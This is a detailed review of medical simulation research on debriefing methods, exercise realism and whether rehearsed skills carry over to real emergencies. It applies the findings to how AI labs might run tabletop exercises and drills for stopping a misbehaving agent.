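The classic experiment, *Value of Debriefing during Simulated Crisis Management* (Savoldelli, Naik and colleagues, 2006), was small, with 42 anesthesia residents. Each resident handled a simulated crisis, received either no debriefing, spoken feedback, or spoken feedback with a video of their performance, and then handled a second crisis. Both groups that received feedback improved in nontechnical skills such as communication and leadership, and the video made no difference. The residents without a debriefing did not improve, likely because people may repeat errors that nobody has told them about (ICU Management & Practice, 2015).

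This result suggests that people learn little from experience alone. A lab that runs a dramatic exercise and sends everyone straight back to work without a debriefing may gain very little from it. But each group had only about 14 residents, and the researchers measured their performance in another simulation rather than with a patient.

Two meta-analyses combine many such experiments and report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary from person to person. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples and found an average improvement of 0.67 standard deviations over no debriefing. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. This is probably the source of the popular claim that debriefs improve performance by 25 percent, but a gain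 of 25 percentile points doesn't mean that a team will stop an agent 25 percent faster. In 2021, Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur pooled 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

Effects of that size would be impressive for an hour's conversation, but I would be careless to promise them to a lab.

 

In an appraisal, Australian Catholic University rates the overall quality of the first meta-analysis as modest and notes that its results varied widely between studies. It rates the second lower because that analysis combined strong and weak study designs, did not analyze how much the results varied, and found mixed evidence on whether unfavorable studies had gone unpublished. The average result is also a poor guide to what any one workplace can expect.

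Some evidence comes from real emergencies as well. Pong, Teo and Cheah (2021), in *Simulation-Based Education in the Training of Newborn Care Providers*, cite reports that structured debriefing of cardiac arrests helped restore patients' circulation faster and improved their neurological condition afterwards. If that holds, a lab could get more from its debriefers with little extra effort by having them debrief real incidents and near misses too.

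### Comparing one method with another

*Examining pediatric resuscitation education using simulation and scripted debriefing* (Cheng, Hunt and colleagues, 2013) is the largest trial of debriefing technique. The researchers randomized 387 people in 90 teams, across 14 simulation programs, to debriefings with or without a script, all led by novices. They also varied the realism of the mannequin, which had no independent effect. According to JAMA Pediatrics' slides about the trial, the scenario lasted 12 minutes and the script was for a 20-minute debriefing. Each team handled one simulated arrest before the debriefing and another after it.

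The researchers measured three outcomes, and the script did not help equally with all of them.

| Outcome | Improvement with script | Improvement without script | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, on a multiple-choice test | 5.3 points (mean) | 3.6 points (mean) | 0.04 |
| Team leader's behavior | 16 points (median) | 8 points (median) | 0.03 |
| Team's clinical performance | 7.9 points (median) | 6.7 points (median) | 0.18 |

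The difference in knowledge is less than two points out of 100, which hardly matters. The difference in leadership is more interesting for AI incidents, where much of the work is directing other people. The quarter of leaders who improved least gained at most about 7 points when debriefed with a script and almost nothing without one. Among those who improved most, leaders debriefed without a script did at least as well. So the script seems to have prevented bad debriefings more than it produced excellent ones. The teams didn't clearly get better at treating the patient, and all the results come from simulations. In Kirkpatrick's terms, even the leadership score measures learning, because nobody observed the leaders back at work.

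The trial compared novice debriefers who had a script with novices who improvised, so it is good evidence for giving a beginner a script. It doesn't directly support advocacy-inquiry, because the script's questions were less open-ended than those in a traditional reflective debriefing. It also did not test whether Rudolph's questions work better than plus-delta, or whether an experienced debriefer needs a script.

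*Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* tested whether a team needs an instructor to debrief. The anesthesiologist Sylvain Boet and colleagues randomized 120 people in 40 operating-room teams. After a simulated crisis, half the teams reviewed a video of it by themselves and half were debriefed by a trained instructor. Both kinds of team did better in a different crisis afterwards, with no significant difference between them. Boet's group had earlier found a similar result in a study of 50 anesthesia residents, with self-debriefing based on video and a rating scale for nontechnical skills.

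These results count against the view that the benefit depends on a skilled questioner, but less than they appear to. With 20 teams on each side, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and the whole benefit of debriefing in the first meta-analysis was 0.67. An instructor could therefore add something useful without the trial detecting it. The self-led teams also had a recording to work from, which most groups don't have when they discuss how an exercise went.

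*Personalized oral debriefing versus standardized multimedia instruction after patient crisis simulation* (Welke et al., 2009) compared trainees who received a personal debriefing with others who received a standard computer-based lesson that took no account of what they had done. The researchers concluded that the lesson may be as effective for teaching nontechnical skills. If so, some of the benefit of debriefing may come simply from hearing what good teamwork involves. An AI lab could test this cheaply, since it can send everyone the same lesson.

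Dreifuerst's 2012 study is the best-known evidence in favor of a particular method. She compared Debriefing for Meaningful Learning with customary debriefing among 238 nursing students, in sessions with 30 minutes of simulation and 30 minutes of debriefing. The students took a 33-item reasoning test three weeks before and three weeks after. The average score in her group rose from 23.3 to 24.3, while in the other group it slipped from 24.4 to 23.9. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups finished less than half a point apart. (The paper also gives a large effect size of 0.84. That figure seems to reflect mostly how well students' first scores predicted their second ones.)

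A more serious problem is that Dreifuerst herself debriefed all the students in the group that used her method, while their usual instructors debriefed the rest. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of having its inventor lead the debriefing, and she presumably knew it better and cared about it more than the other instructors did. She acknowledges the problem and asks for studies with other debriefers. *Enhancing Clinical Reasoning Through Simulation Debriefing* repeated the comparison at several sites with the same reasoning test, again without full randomization. A reasoning test also doesn't show what a nurse does when a patient deteriorates.

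A minor result of Dreifuerst's suggests that feedback forms may be a poor measure of how much a debriefing improves reasoning. Her students rated their debriefings much higher than the other students rated theirs, at 5.58 against 4.23. But across all the students, these ratings accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in how much their reasoning improved.

Using video in debriefings has been tested more than most features, but there is little evidence that it helps. Pong and colleagues describe a comparison in newborn resuscitation training in which people improved equally with and without video. A 2014 meta-analysis of debriefing led by Cheng also found no clear advantage, though few of the studies addressed the question. Poor reporting makes such reviews difficult. Of the 140 nursing studies Fegran and colleagues examined, 30 did not describe their debriefing method at all.

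Recent work considers other ways to run a debriefing but has not settled whether the method matters. Kumar, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the role of self-led debriefings within simulation-based education*, ask whether it is time to challenge the preference for facilitators. Alnazawi and Almarhabi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education*, review AI tools that could assist facilitators. *A combined approach of simulation-based “debriefing with good judgment” and case-based learning*, a study of Chinese residents, finds no conclusive evidence that any one debriefing model is superior.

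### Training and checking the debriefer

Rudolph and colleagues had trained nearly 200 medical educators by 2006. Most could use advocacy-inquiry competently after about two days of lectures and practice, but expertise took much longer. Even at their own center, about half of the teaching staff had not yet been trained. Lomuscio and colleagues found that 64 percent of the Italian simulation centers had debriefers with advanced training, compared with 23 percent of the nursing programs. Only about a quarter of each group evaluated their debriefers. Most of the institutions they contacted didn't reply, and those that did may well have been the keener ones.

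The usual tool for evaluating a debriefing is the Debriefing Assessment for Simulation in Healthcare (DASH). An observer or participant scores the debriefer from 1 to 7 on six things: setting up an engaging environment, maintaining it, organizing the session, provoking discussion, exploring gaps in performance, and helping people achieve or sustain good practice. For a lab, the score for exploring gaps is probably the most revealing, since a debriefer can run a pleasant and orderly session while avoiding every awkward moment in the exercise.

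Debriefers can also be debriefed themselves. Armijo-Rivera and colleagues studied one expert who coached 15 novices this way, immediately after each had led a session with students. The researchers gave the expert average DASH scores between 6.8 and 7.0, a range too narrow to separate good coaching from excellent coaching with much confidence. The study did not measure whether the novices' students learned more. The researchers noted that the expert stopped novices from starting with the negatives in 67 percent of their ratings, but the expert reported doing so in only 33 percent of sessions. The expert had 20 years' experience and still differed this much from observers, so a lab shouldn't rely on a beginner's account of how their own session went.

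Adopting a debriefing framework doesn't ensure that facilitators follow it. Smith, Kleinheksel and Tews (2025), in *Evaluating facilitator adherence to a newly adopted simulation debriefing framework*, developed a rubric to check whether facilitators were using PEARLS. A lab could more simply have an observer tick off each part of the script as the debriefer reaches it.

### Who should lead a lab's debriefing, and with what script

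For a small drill, the team can probably debrief itself if it has a checklist and a record of what happened. Boet's results make this reasonable, and it is the only arrangement that a busy on-call team is likely to keep up. The record matters because, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Post-Training Feedback*, debriefings work best with specific examples of good and bad performance, whoever leads them. AI teams' chat messages and system logs are already timestamped, so the team can check when the first warning arrived.

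An exercise for executives needs a facilitator who is not one of them. According to Hirsch's summary in *Debriefs increase team performance by 20%*, the Tannenbaum and Cerasoli meta-analysis gives some support to using an objective facilitator and a structured discussion. Rank is a stronger reason, because if the chief executive's request for proof delayed the pause, the chief executive should not be the one to ask why nobody paused. The facilitator should not manage any of the participants or depend on them for promotion. They also need enough technical knowledge, or an engineer beside them, to notice when an answer makes no sense. A lab without such a person could borrow a facilitator from a hospital's simulation center and supply the engineer itself.

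How long to allow is mostly a matter of custom. The sessions in Cheng's trial ran for 20 minutes after a 12-minute scenario, and Dreifuerst gave equal time to each. Italian simulation centers tended to spend about twice as long on debriefing as on the simulation, while the nursing programs often spent half as long or less. A tabletop may need a smaller share than a medical simulation, because the participants have been explaining themselves throughout. But ten minutes after two hours is far outside the range that researchers have tested. With two hours in all, a lab could spend 10 minutes on the pre-briefing, 55 on the scenario and 55 on a debriefing along these lines:

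1. Reactions, 5 minutes. "How was that?" Then wait for at least three people to answer, with the most senior person last.
2. Description, 5 minutes. "Can someone say in a minute what was going on?" If two people disagree about when the incident began, come back to it later.
3. Plus-delta, 10 minutes, on a board. "What would you keep, what would you change, and how?"
4. Two or three decisions, 25 minutes. "I saw this. I was worried because of that. How did it look to you?" Then ask, "Who else saw it that way?"
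5. Close, 10 minutes. "What will you do differently the next time you're on call?" Faults in tools, permissions or contact lists go on a separate list for someone to fix.

A first-time debriefer can read the lines out word for word. Eppich and Cheng found that novices were glad to use the exact phrases at first, then began to change them as they gained confidence. If the fourth step is too difficult for the person available, they can spend the time on plus-delta and direct advice instead, which no trial has shown to be worse for the lab.

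### A trial that would settle the choice

A useful trial would compare the methods a lab is choosing between. Researchers would randomize whole teams to either plus-delta with a script or advocacy-inquiry with a trained debriefer. Both groups would do the same exercise and spend the same time on the debriefing. Each group would need several debriefers, so that one person's skill could not explain the result.

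The main measurement would come a month or two later, when each team faced an unannounced functional drill with a different scenario. Observers who didn't know which debriefing a team had received would record how long the first warning took to reach someone with authority and whether the logs survived the shutdown. Secondary measures would be a knowledge test and psychological safety. *Effect of combined individual–collective debriefing of participants in interprofessional simulation courses* (Houzé-Cerfon, Boet and colleagues, 2020) assessed psychological safety along with performance in a trial across several centers.

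Part of this design already exists in medicine. *Using scripts to improve the state-wide delivery of simulated resuscitation education* describes the plan for a multi-site trial of debriefing scripts. The plan accounts for differences between sites and includes separate analyses by center size and debriefer experience. The analysis by experience could show whether scripts help people who already know how to debrief, which Cheng's trial left open.

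Comparing debriefing methods for AI incidents is difficult because it requires so many teams. To reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers would need roughly 63 teams in each group, or 126 in all. To detect a difference of 0.3, which might still be worthwhile, they would need about 350 in all. No lab has that many incident teams. A group of large deployers might have enough if they agreed to run the same drill and share the results, and a hospital network could run such a study sooner.

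## How realistic an exercise needs to be

The planners of the executives' tabletop could have described the runaway agent in a paragraph of text, or they could have hired actors, filmed a news bulletin and built a fake control room. Medical educators have faced a similar choice for decades, between teaching resuscitation on a plain plastic body and on one that breathes and has a pulse. Their research suggests that how an exercise looks matters less than people tend to expect, and less than whether participants have to do the real task. Planners can therefore save money on scenery, but they can't assume that a tabletop is as good as a drill.

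### Three kinds of realism

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real thing. In 2007, the simulation researchers Peter Dieckmann, David Gaba and Marcus Rall distinguished three kinds of resemblance. The physical mode covers anything a person could measure in centimeters, grams or seconds. The semantical mode covers information and how facts relate, and the phenomenal mode covers the direct experience of being in the situation. Rudolph and colleagues use the plainer names physical, conceptual and emotional realism.

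*Expert opinions on the authenticity of moulage in simulation* (Stokes-Parish, Duvivier and Jolly, 2019), a study of special-effects makeup, illustrates conceptual realism with a bleeding patient. If the patient bleeds, the blood pressure has to fall, but it doesn't matter whether a monitor displays the number or an instructor reads it out. One expert consulted for the study said a red cloth could stand for the blood if the learner was willing to accept it.

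In an AI exercise, a fake alert has physical realism if it looks like the lab's own alerts. The scenario has conceptual realism if the agent's jobs stop when an engineer revokes the only key those jobs were using. It has emotional realism if that engineer feels torn about waking the head of research.

People seem to forgive physical flaws more easily than conceptual ones. In *From fairies to SimMan* (2016), a qualitative study of simulation in medical education, participants tolerated lapses in physical realism but had very little tolerance for lapses in conceptual realism. *Resuscitation simulation among people who are likely to witness opioid overdose* describes something similar. Many participants liked the mannequin's weight, but one who had been involved in nearly ten real overdoses said the simulation felt the same because it was the "same kind of situation". These are opinions about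 how an exercise felt, so they show what keeps people involved rather than what they learn.

Engineers will probably accept a mock dashboard in the wrong colors much more readily than a log in which the agent uses a key that someone revoked ten minutes earlier. If they notice the contradiction, they may start looking for the planners' mistakes instead of the agent's. The facilitator therefore needs a technical person nearby who can invent an answer consistent with the scenario when somebody asks for a record that nobody prepared.

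Some complaints about realism are defensive. Rudolph, Raemer and Simon (2014), in *Establishing a Safe Container for Learning in Simulation*, note that people who feel threatened may protect themselves by mocking the simulation. If an engineer says, "I'd have caught it with the real dashboard," the debriefer can ask what the real dashboard would have shown. Sometimes the engineer will be right, and then the planners should fix the exercise.

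### Matching the exercise to the task

Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, propose abandoning the word "fidelity". They had tried to rate the fidelity of simulators for a large review, but couldn't agree with one another or even stay consistent individually. The same mannequin head might be a poor model for putting a tube into the windpipe but a good one for passing a tube through the nose into the stomach. One member of the team wondered why they were scoring dead animal tissue below plastic when the tissue looks and behaves much more like a human body.

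They replace the word with two terms. Physical resemblance is how the simulator looks, sounds, feels and smells. Functional task alignment is how well the exercise matches what people must do in the real task. They argue that functional task alignment usually matters more. In one of their examples, another team successfully trained doctors to guide a scope through the urinary tract using a model made from a coffee cup and drinking straws. Experts had first worked out which features of the real procedure the model needed to reproduce. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives a similar example, in which doctors practice ultrasound-guided access to blood vessels on chicken breasts.

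Cheap models aren't always good enough, though. Hamstra and colleagues point out that a surgeon may need realistic tissue to practice handling it, but not to practice making decisions or talking to the team. An experienced heart surgeon may see no point in practicing on pig valves that no longer feel right. But according to *Simulation-based education in urology*, too much realism can distract and overload novices. A lab's senior engineers probably need realistic logs, while its board members would learn very little from them.

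Brazil (2022) argues in *Sociological Fidelity in Healthcare Simulation* that team training should recreate the effects of power, hierarchy and professional boundaries, or its lessons may not carry over to real work. In an AI exercise, a friendly colleague playing the head of research might agree to a pause as soon as a junior engineer asks for one. The engineer then gets no practice in asking someone who is reluctant to agree.

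Functional task alignment is harder to judge for AI incidents than for surgery, because thousands of surgeons can say what an operation demands but few people have had to stop a misbehaving agent. Planners could reasonably disagree about which parts of stopping one are difficult, so they should ask people who have handled real incidents, including ordinary outages and security breaches.

### What the comparisons found

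Most studies of expensive, realistic simulators compare people who trained on one with people who had no training, so they can't show whether a cheaper, less realistic simulator would have worked as well. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, found 24 studies that compared the two directly, covering listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and complex tasks such as resuscitation. Both types were consistently better than no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the realistic type, which can cost close to six figures, and the average differences were only 1 to 2 percent.

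A few of these comparisons tested people on patients. *Improving Patient Safety through Simulation Training in Anesthesiology* describes one in which residents practiced epidurals (injections of anesthetic near the spine) on either a high- or low-fidelity model. Observers then graded videos of the residents treating patients, without knowing which model each had used, and found no significant difference. But trials like these are often small. Another in the same review, on placing breathing tubes, had 14 people in each group, too few to rule out a useful difference.

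The results for life-support training are more favorable to realism. *The use of high-fidelity manikins for advanced life support training* (Cheng, Lockey and colleagues, 2015) pooled trials of more and less realistic mannequins, and *Manikin physical realism for resuscitation education* (Donoghue, Allan and colleagues, 2025) updated that review. Another meta-analysis, *Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training*, tests realism less directly because its comparison group includes people who had ordinary lessons without simulation.

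| Review | Studies included | Advantage in skill at the end of the course, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | Skill later on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2015 | 14 | 0.59 (0.13 to 1.05) | No significant advantage at one year |
| Donoghue and colleagues, 2025 | 21 | 0.66 (0.08 to 1.25) | Better in one of three trials at three months or more |
| *Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training* | 25 | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.04) | No significant advantage at one year |

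The agreement between the reviews is weaker support than it appears, because two-thirds of the studies in the 2025 review were already in the 2015 one. Results also varied greatly between trials, and nearly half of the randomized trials in the 2025 review found no significant difference. Donoghue and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on skill as very low. They found no clear benefit for knowledge, and none of their studies measured how participants later cared for patients.

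In one of those trials, 86 American medical students learned advanced life support. At the end of the course, the group with the realistic mannequin scored 83 percent and the other group 70 percent. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly. Practicing on a realistic mannequin may partly teach people how to perform on a mannequin. That would also help explain why realism shows more benefit in life-support trials than in Norman's wider collection, but nobody has shown that it's the reason.

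Nursing research doesn't settle how realistic an exercise needs to be. Reviews such as *Effects of high-fidelity simulation on nursing students' learning outcomes in critical care* (La Cerra, Dante and Caponnetto, 2019) cover the effects of high-fidelity simulation, but a designer needs to know what the extra realism adds to a simpler simulation. Donoghue and colleagues include a few direct comparisons among nursing students, with conflicting results. In a trial of 90 students in Jordan, those who trained on the more realistic mannequin were better at basic life support and still ahead three months later, with an average skill score of 12.8 against 10.3. A trial of 49 American students learning advanced life support found no significant difference after two weeks or two months.

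Realism can also make people overconfident. Donoghue and colleagues include a German trial of 135 medical students who trained on either a realistic mannequin or a simpler one. Both groups knew about the same amount afterwards, but the students with the simpler mannequin did better on several practical points, such as continuing chest compressions while the defibrillator charged. According to the original paper's title, the realistic version led to overconfidence. Planners should be wary if participants praise an elaborate AI exercise for how real it felt.

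In almost all of these comparisons, both groups physically practiced the task. The students with the plain mannequin still pressed on its chest. Nobody compared them with students who sat at a table and only described what they would do, so the research doesn't support replacing a drill with a conversation.

### Mass-casualty exercises on a whiteboard

The Emergo Train System, which hospitals use to rehearse disasters, may be the closest medical equivalent to an inexpensive AI exercise. Whiteboards stand for the disaster scene and the hospital's departments, and magnetic symbols stand for staff, equipment and casualties. The system has more than 800 casualty profiles, each listing the person's injuries and how long treatment takes. Staff decide in real time where to send people.

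*Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers*, by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, reviewed 36 studies from 1990 to 2019. Thirty were about live exercises, in which staff act out the response with real equipment and often with actors as casualties. Only six were about low-fidelity simulations such as Emergo. Both types of exercise exposed gaps in hospitals' plans, led hospitals to revise them and helped staff understand their roles. In one Emergo-type exercise based on a real disaster, participants made almost the same surgical decisions as the original responders.

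The reviewers conclude that the two types produce comparable learning, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. They listed the benefits that separate studies reported and did not assess the quality of those studies. Five of the 36 didn't describe how the exercise was evaluated. Only studies of live exercises reported findings about teamwork or about command and coordination, which are central to an AI incident. The whiteboard method may be weak in these areas, or the six studies of it may have been too few to cover them.

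Ratwatte and colleagues also claim that a recent Emergo exercise "made a significant difference" when health staff responded to a real mass-casualty incident. Their only source is a study of the response to a terrorist attack. That study isn't one of the 36 they reviewed, and its lead author, Elena Skryabina, is also an author of the review. The claim may be true, but one incident is weak evidence that what people learn from Emergo generally carries over to real emergencies.

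Unlike an ordinary tabletop, Emergo also limits participants to the resources shown on the whiteboard, and AI planners could copy this. If every operating room is full, participants can't simply say that one is free. An AI lab could make a card for each person on call and measure how long the main tasks take. If revoking an agent's access took 40 minutes in the last drill, the engineer's card stays on that task for 40 minutes of scenario time, and somebody else has to search the logs. This would cost almost nothing and would stop participants from doing everything at once.

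### What only a real attempt reveals

Realism is easier to justify when an exercise is meant to find faults. In some of the live exercises that Ratwatte and colleagues reviewed, actors revealed language barriers that planners had not foreseen. In others, planners learned that contaminated casualties could wander into clean parts of the hospital. These problems came up because people were moving around a real building.

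In a tabletop exercise, people describe their systems as they believe them to be. An engineer may say that the logs go back 90 days and discover only in a drill that someone reduced this to 14 to save money. A phone update may have stopped the paging app from sounding at night. The incident team's shared document may require a login from the same system that the team has just shut down. Even a good facilitator may well not think to ask about these problems.

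Realistic conditions can also create pressure. *Manikins versus simulated patients in emergency medicine training* cites evidence that simulated emergencies may cause students as much stress as real ones cause doctors. In *How interprofessional simulation supports medical students' transition to clinical practice*, students found the simulation realistic partly because they had to phone for help and wait for a response. Neither finding shows that stress improved later performance at work. But waiting for a reply is a large part of many incidents, and a tabletop usually skips it because someone says "I'd call security" and the discussion moves on.

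Live exercises can create risks as well as expense. During one hospital drill, staff had difficulty telling the actors from real patients, which put the patients at risk. An AI lab could cause the same confusion by sending false alerts to its on-call team. Every message in the drill should include the word "exercise", somebody outside the drill should watch for real alerts, and everyone should know the phrase that immediately stops the exercise.

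### What to make real in an AI drill

For a lab, the parts of an exercise that look expensive are mostly the least important. The parts that should be real are often tools and people the lab already has.

| Feature | What to use | What a substitute could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Paging | The real system and that night's real schedule | A silent phone, or a gap between shifts |
| Logs | Invented records in the real log tool, which each person opens with their own account | Missing permissions, slow searches or deleted records |
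| Shutdown | The real commands, on a test agent | How long the shutdown takes and what it erases |
| Permission to pause | The person who has the power to decide, or their actual deputy | Reluctance to ask, or to say yes |
| Evidence | Incomplete, conflicting reports that arrive over time | The temptation to wait for proof |

The person who can pause a training run is likely to be the hardest participant to get, because they are busy and may think a stand-in would do. If they can give only 20 minutes, the planners should time the drill so that the request reaches them then. If they are unreachable, the team should have to find the deputy, as it would in a real incident. Pausing the run should also have a realistic downside, so a manager who would lose a week of training time should be there to say so.

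Planners can create good evidence for the scenario with some thought and hardly any money. Suppose a billing record shows the agent's jobs on an outside account, the security tool shows no data leaving the company, and an engineer vaguely remembers approving an account like that in the spring. All three could be true whether the agent is harmless or not. The planners should decide beforehand what actually happened, so that later clues fit, and keep it to themselves until the team has decided what to do. Working through conflicting evidence of this kind is part of the task, but participants will resent contradictions caused by the planners' carelessness.

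Most other parts of the exercise can be simple. A colleague can record a customer's complaint on a phone, and another can play the worried official. A mock news page needs a headline, two paragraphs, and a label saying it is fake in case someone forwards it.

The realism an exercise needs can depend on the participant's job. A line of text about an angry reporter is enough for an engineer, but a press officer has to answer the reporter, so someone should call and ask awkward questions. Similarly, a video needs to look convincing if the team has to decide whether it is a deepfake. Executives can do much of their part at a table, as long as they actually write the messages they would send.

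### A test for tabletops

Researchers could test how realistic the exercise looks and how realistic its tasks are in the same trial. Half the teams would get a polished scenario with video, actors and mock screens, and half would get the same facts as plain text. Within each half, some teams would say what they would do, while the others would send the page, search the logs and draft the notice. All teams would spend the same time on the exercise and have the same debriefing. Cheng's trial of debriefing scripts used this kind of design to vary both the script and the mannequin.

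Every team would later face the same kind of unannounced drill as in the debriefing trial. If Hamstra and colleagues are right, polish should make little difference to how teams perform, and doing the tasks should make a large one. If teams that only talked do as well as teams that did the tasks, labs can reasonably save the cost of most drills. About 126 teams, the number the debriefing trial needs, would be enough to detect a moderate effect of either polish or doing the tasks, provided that polish doesn't change the effect of doing the tasks.

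The final drill would favor teams that had already used the tools, just as a test on a mannequin may favor people who trained on one. Some of that advantage is legitimate, since a real incident also requires the tools. Researchers could limit the rest by choosing a scenario that needs different commands from those practiced and by scoring the team's decisions separately from its skill with the tools.

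A single lab can get a rougher answer by holding a tabletop on one scenario, listing the faults it finds, and running the same scenario as a drill two weeks later, fixing only the dangerous faults in between. For another scenario it would hold the drill first, because a second exercise usually finds something new whatever the format. If the drills keep finding serious faults that the tabletops missed, the lab should move some of its budget from tabletops to drills.

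## Whether rehearsed skills show up in real emergencies

A lab that moves money from tabletops to drills assumes that people will do in a real incident what they did in the drill. Most of the controlled evidence on this comes from maternity wards. A hospital in Bristol, England, began training its staff together in 2000, and over the next few years injuries to babies fell steeply. But in large trials of similar training in Scotland and the Netherlands, mothers and babies did about as well without it. Some of the reasons for this difference suggest that the training was only a small part of what went right in Bristol, which matters to anyone designing an AI exercise.

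### The Bristol results

The program, called Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training (PROMPT), began at Southmead Hospital. Midwives, obstetricians, anesthesiologists and support staff rehearse rare emergencies together every year, usually on their own ward. One is shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head is out but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone. Staff have a few minutes to free the shoulder with a known set of maneuvers. Pulling on the head instead can damage the nerves to the baby's arm, sometimes for life.

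In studies published in 2006 and 2008, Tim Draycott, a senior obstetrician at the hospital, and colleagues compared births before and after the training began. Another study did the same for cord prolapse, in which the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby and the baby can lose its oxygen supply. Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025) collect the main figures in *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*. Most of the team work at a German hospital that uses the program, so they are not neutral.

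| What the Bristol studies measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Apgar score of 6 or lower, five minutes after birth | 0.87% of 8,430 births | 0.44% of 11,030 births |
| Brain injury from lack of oxygen | 0.27% of 8,430 births | 0.14% of 11,030 births |
| Injury to the baby when a shoulder was stuck | 9.3% of 324 cases | 2.3% of 262 cases |
| Time from diagnosing cord prolapse to delivery | 25 minutes (34 cases) | 14 minutes (28 cases) |

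The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance. In 2016, Joanna Crofts and colleagues published a follow-up covering 12 years of training. By 2009–2012, the injury rate among babies whose shoulders got stuck during birth had fallen to 1.4 percent, and the hospital went ten years without a permanent injury of this kind.

But the injury rate per case can fall without anyone being safer, because trained staff may start to diagnose shoulder dystocia in mild cases they would once have ignored, and these rarely injure the baby. This seems to have happened at the German hospital. *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury* reports that staff there diagnosed the problem in 0.27 percent of births before the training and 0.50 percent afterwards. Nerve injuries fell from 7 in 48 cases to 1 in 23, which could easily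 be chance, while cases of oxygen deprivation rose from 3 to 4. The 2025 review nevertheless says that the hospital "substantially reduced adverse outcomes".

In Bristol, injuries first fell from about 19 to about 5 in 10,000 vaginal births. (A table in the review gives higher counts for both periods, but on those counts the fall is still more than two-thirds.) Extra diagnoses can't explain this first fall, because staff diagnosed a stuck shoulder in 2.0 percent of births both before the training and soon after it began. Extra diagnoses probably explain some of the later improvement, since staff were diagnosing the problem in 3.3 percent of births by 2009–2012.

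The cord study may be the most useful for AI teams, because it measured what people did. Staff took steps to relieve pressure on the cord in 35 percent of cases before the training and 82 percent afterwards. They also delivered the baby 11 minutes sooner. Admissions to intensive care fell from 38 to 22 percent, but there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence of a change in behavior, Kirkpatrick's third level, but only weak evidence that the babies did better.

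Other hospitals that adopted the program reported mixed results. At a hospital in Kansas, nerve injuries in stuck-shoulder births fell from 10.7 percent to zero. In eight Australian units with a total of 43,408 births, fewer babies had a low Apgar score one minute after birth, but the rates of low scores at five minutes and of major bleeding after birth did not change.

### Infections and cardiac arrests

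Outside maternity care, supporters of simulation often cite work on mastery learning. In 2009, Jeffrey Barsuk and colleagues reported that bloodstream infections fell in an intensive care unit after its trainee doctors had passed a mastery course in inserting central lines. They compared the unit with its own past and with another intensive care unit in the same hospital, whose doctors had not taken the course. The second comparison makes this study stronger than the Bristol ones, because a hospital-wide hygiene campaign would have affected both units. It also helps that the task is narrow, since a doctor can cause an infection by mishandling a few sterile steps, and the course drilled those steps.

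Diane Wayne and colleagues had examined records of real cardiac arrests a year earlier. Teams whose leaders had trained on a simulator followed the resuscitation guidelines more closely than teams whose leaders had received the usual training. The leaders were not randomly assigned to their training, and the researchers did not show that more patients survived. Still, the study had a comparison group from the same hospital, and it is fairly direct evidence that people use in an emergency what they practiced beforehand.

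Two studies from 2011 provide weaker evidence. At a children's hospital, Pamela Andreatta and colleagues found that survival after real cardiac arrests rose as staff held more mock codes, which are rehearsals of a cardiac arrest. But other improvements at the hospital over those years could also explain the rise. William Riley and colleagues compared classroom lessons in teamwork, the same lessons plus in situ simulation, and no training. Harm at birth fell clearly only where staff also had the simulation. This comparison is especially useful to an AI lab because it tests practicing teamwork against only talking about it. However, each group had only one hospital, so a good new head midwife could have produced the same result.

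*Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, a recent review, still finds limited evidence on deaths and major complications, most of it from small, single-site studies with short follow-up.

### The trials in Scotland and the Netherlands

Bristol's success persuaded the Scottish government to support PROMPT, and the program's developers saw a chance to test it properly. *THISTLE* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2017), the plan for the trial, explains that the good results had come mostly from single hospitals run by enthusiasts. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital eventually gets the training, in random order. During the rollout, researchers can compare trained hospitals with those still waiting, so a nationwide trend affects both groups.

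Twelve large maternity units each sent two midwives, an obstetrician and an anesthesiologist to a two-day course. Each team of four was given a box of materials and advice by phone and email, and was asked to train all its colleagues within a year. The outcome was the share of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 at five minutes, much as in Draycott's first study.

In *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues report results for 87,204 births. Low scores rose from 1.32 to 1.59 percent during the trial. After allowing for that trend, the odds of a low score were 21 percent lower in units that were due to have started the training. That reduction would be useful if real, but the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, ran from 37 percent lower to 1 percent higher,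 so the data are also consistent with no effect.

But some units had started early, others late, and two never started. When the researchers used each unit's actual start date, the odds were 1 percent higher with training, with an interval from 16 percent lower to 22 percent higher. If the training worked, using the actual dates should have made the benefit clearer. However, chance no longer determined when each unit started in this second analysis, so the units that started early may have differed from the rest. Neither analysis is consistent with a halving of low scores like the one in Bristol. Papageorgiou and colleagues wrongly list the trial under "worsened outcomes", since it shows no harm from the training either.

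The Dutch trial, known as TOSTI, tested a different course (Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues, 2017, *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*). It randomly assigned 12 maternity units to a day of teamwork training at a simulation center and 12 to none. The trial included 28,657 women, and the overall rate of complications in the following year was the same in both groups, with an odds ratio of 1.0 (interval 0.80 to 1.3).

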